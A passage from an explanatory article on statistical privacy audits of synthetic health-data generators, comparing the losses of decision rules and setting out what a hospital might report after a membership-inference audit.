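| Usual audit, power 0.9 | 50 | 25 | 475 | 75 | 275 |
| Reversed test, clears 24% of sound generators | 25 | 380 | 605 | 405 | 3,445 |
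| Reversed test, clears 80% of sound generators | 25 | 100 | 325 | 125 | 925 |
| Publish nothing | 0 | 500 | 500 | 500 | 4,500 |

When wrongful release is the worse mistake, the reversed test with plenty of data has the lowest loss. In that case, the usual audit with low power has six times the loss of publishing nothing. When the two mistakes are equally bad, or wrongful refusal is worse, the usual audit with high power is best.

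The table overstates how well the reversed test performs because it assumes that the attack can detect every violation. If the attack could not distinguish 100 of the 500 leaky generators from perfectly safe ones, the better reversed test would clear about 80 of those 100. Wrongful releases would rise from 25 to 100, and the cost in the fourth column from 325 to 1,000. The hospital also has to guess how common violations are. If it believes before the audit that only 5% of generators like its own are in violation, q is already below 10% and the audit may add little to the decision.

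### What to report

A reader can judge an audit only if the hospital explains how it reached its verdict. Haney and colleagues say the result depends strongly on the choice of canaries, attacker knowledge and attacks. *An Energy-Driven Framework for Privacy-Aware Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) also recommends that auditors use separate records to fit an attack, set its threshold and evaluate it. It qualifies its own verdict, saying that results near chance indicate limited success "for the evaluated attacks and candidate population".

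Here is what the hospital might report after getting 52 of 100 guesses right:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| What the hospital will release | One table of 10,000 rows, with no access to the model |
| Risk bound, and when and why the hospital chose it | This attack's accuracy must be below 55%, chosen with a patient panel before training |
| Null hypothesis and error rate | Accuracy is at least 55%; at most a 5% chance of wrongly clearing the table |
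| Test records | 100 patients, with a coin toss deciding whether to train on each; 20 have rare cancers |
| Attacker's knowledge | The table and 5,000 reference records |
| Attacks | All 13 attacks tried, with the reported one chosen on separate records |
| Raw results | 52 correct out of 100, with true and false positives at each threshold, and separate results for rare cancers |
| Limits | Accuracy of at most 61% at 95% confidence, for this attack and this table |
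| Power | A 24% chance of clearing a table that leaks nothing |
| Earlier attempts | Two failed audits, with the changes made after each |
| Independence | Who chose the attacks, who paid for the audit, and who gains from release |
| Decision | Do not publish; collect at least 620 guesses and test again at a stricter error rate |
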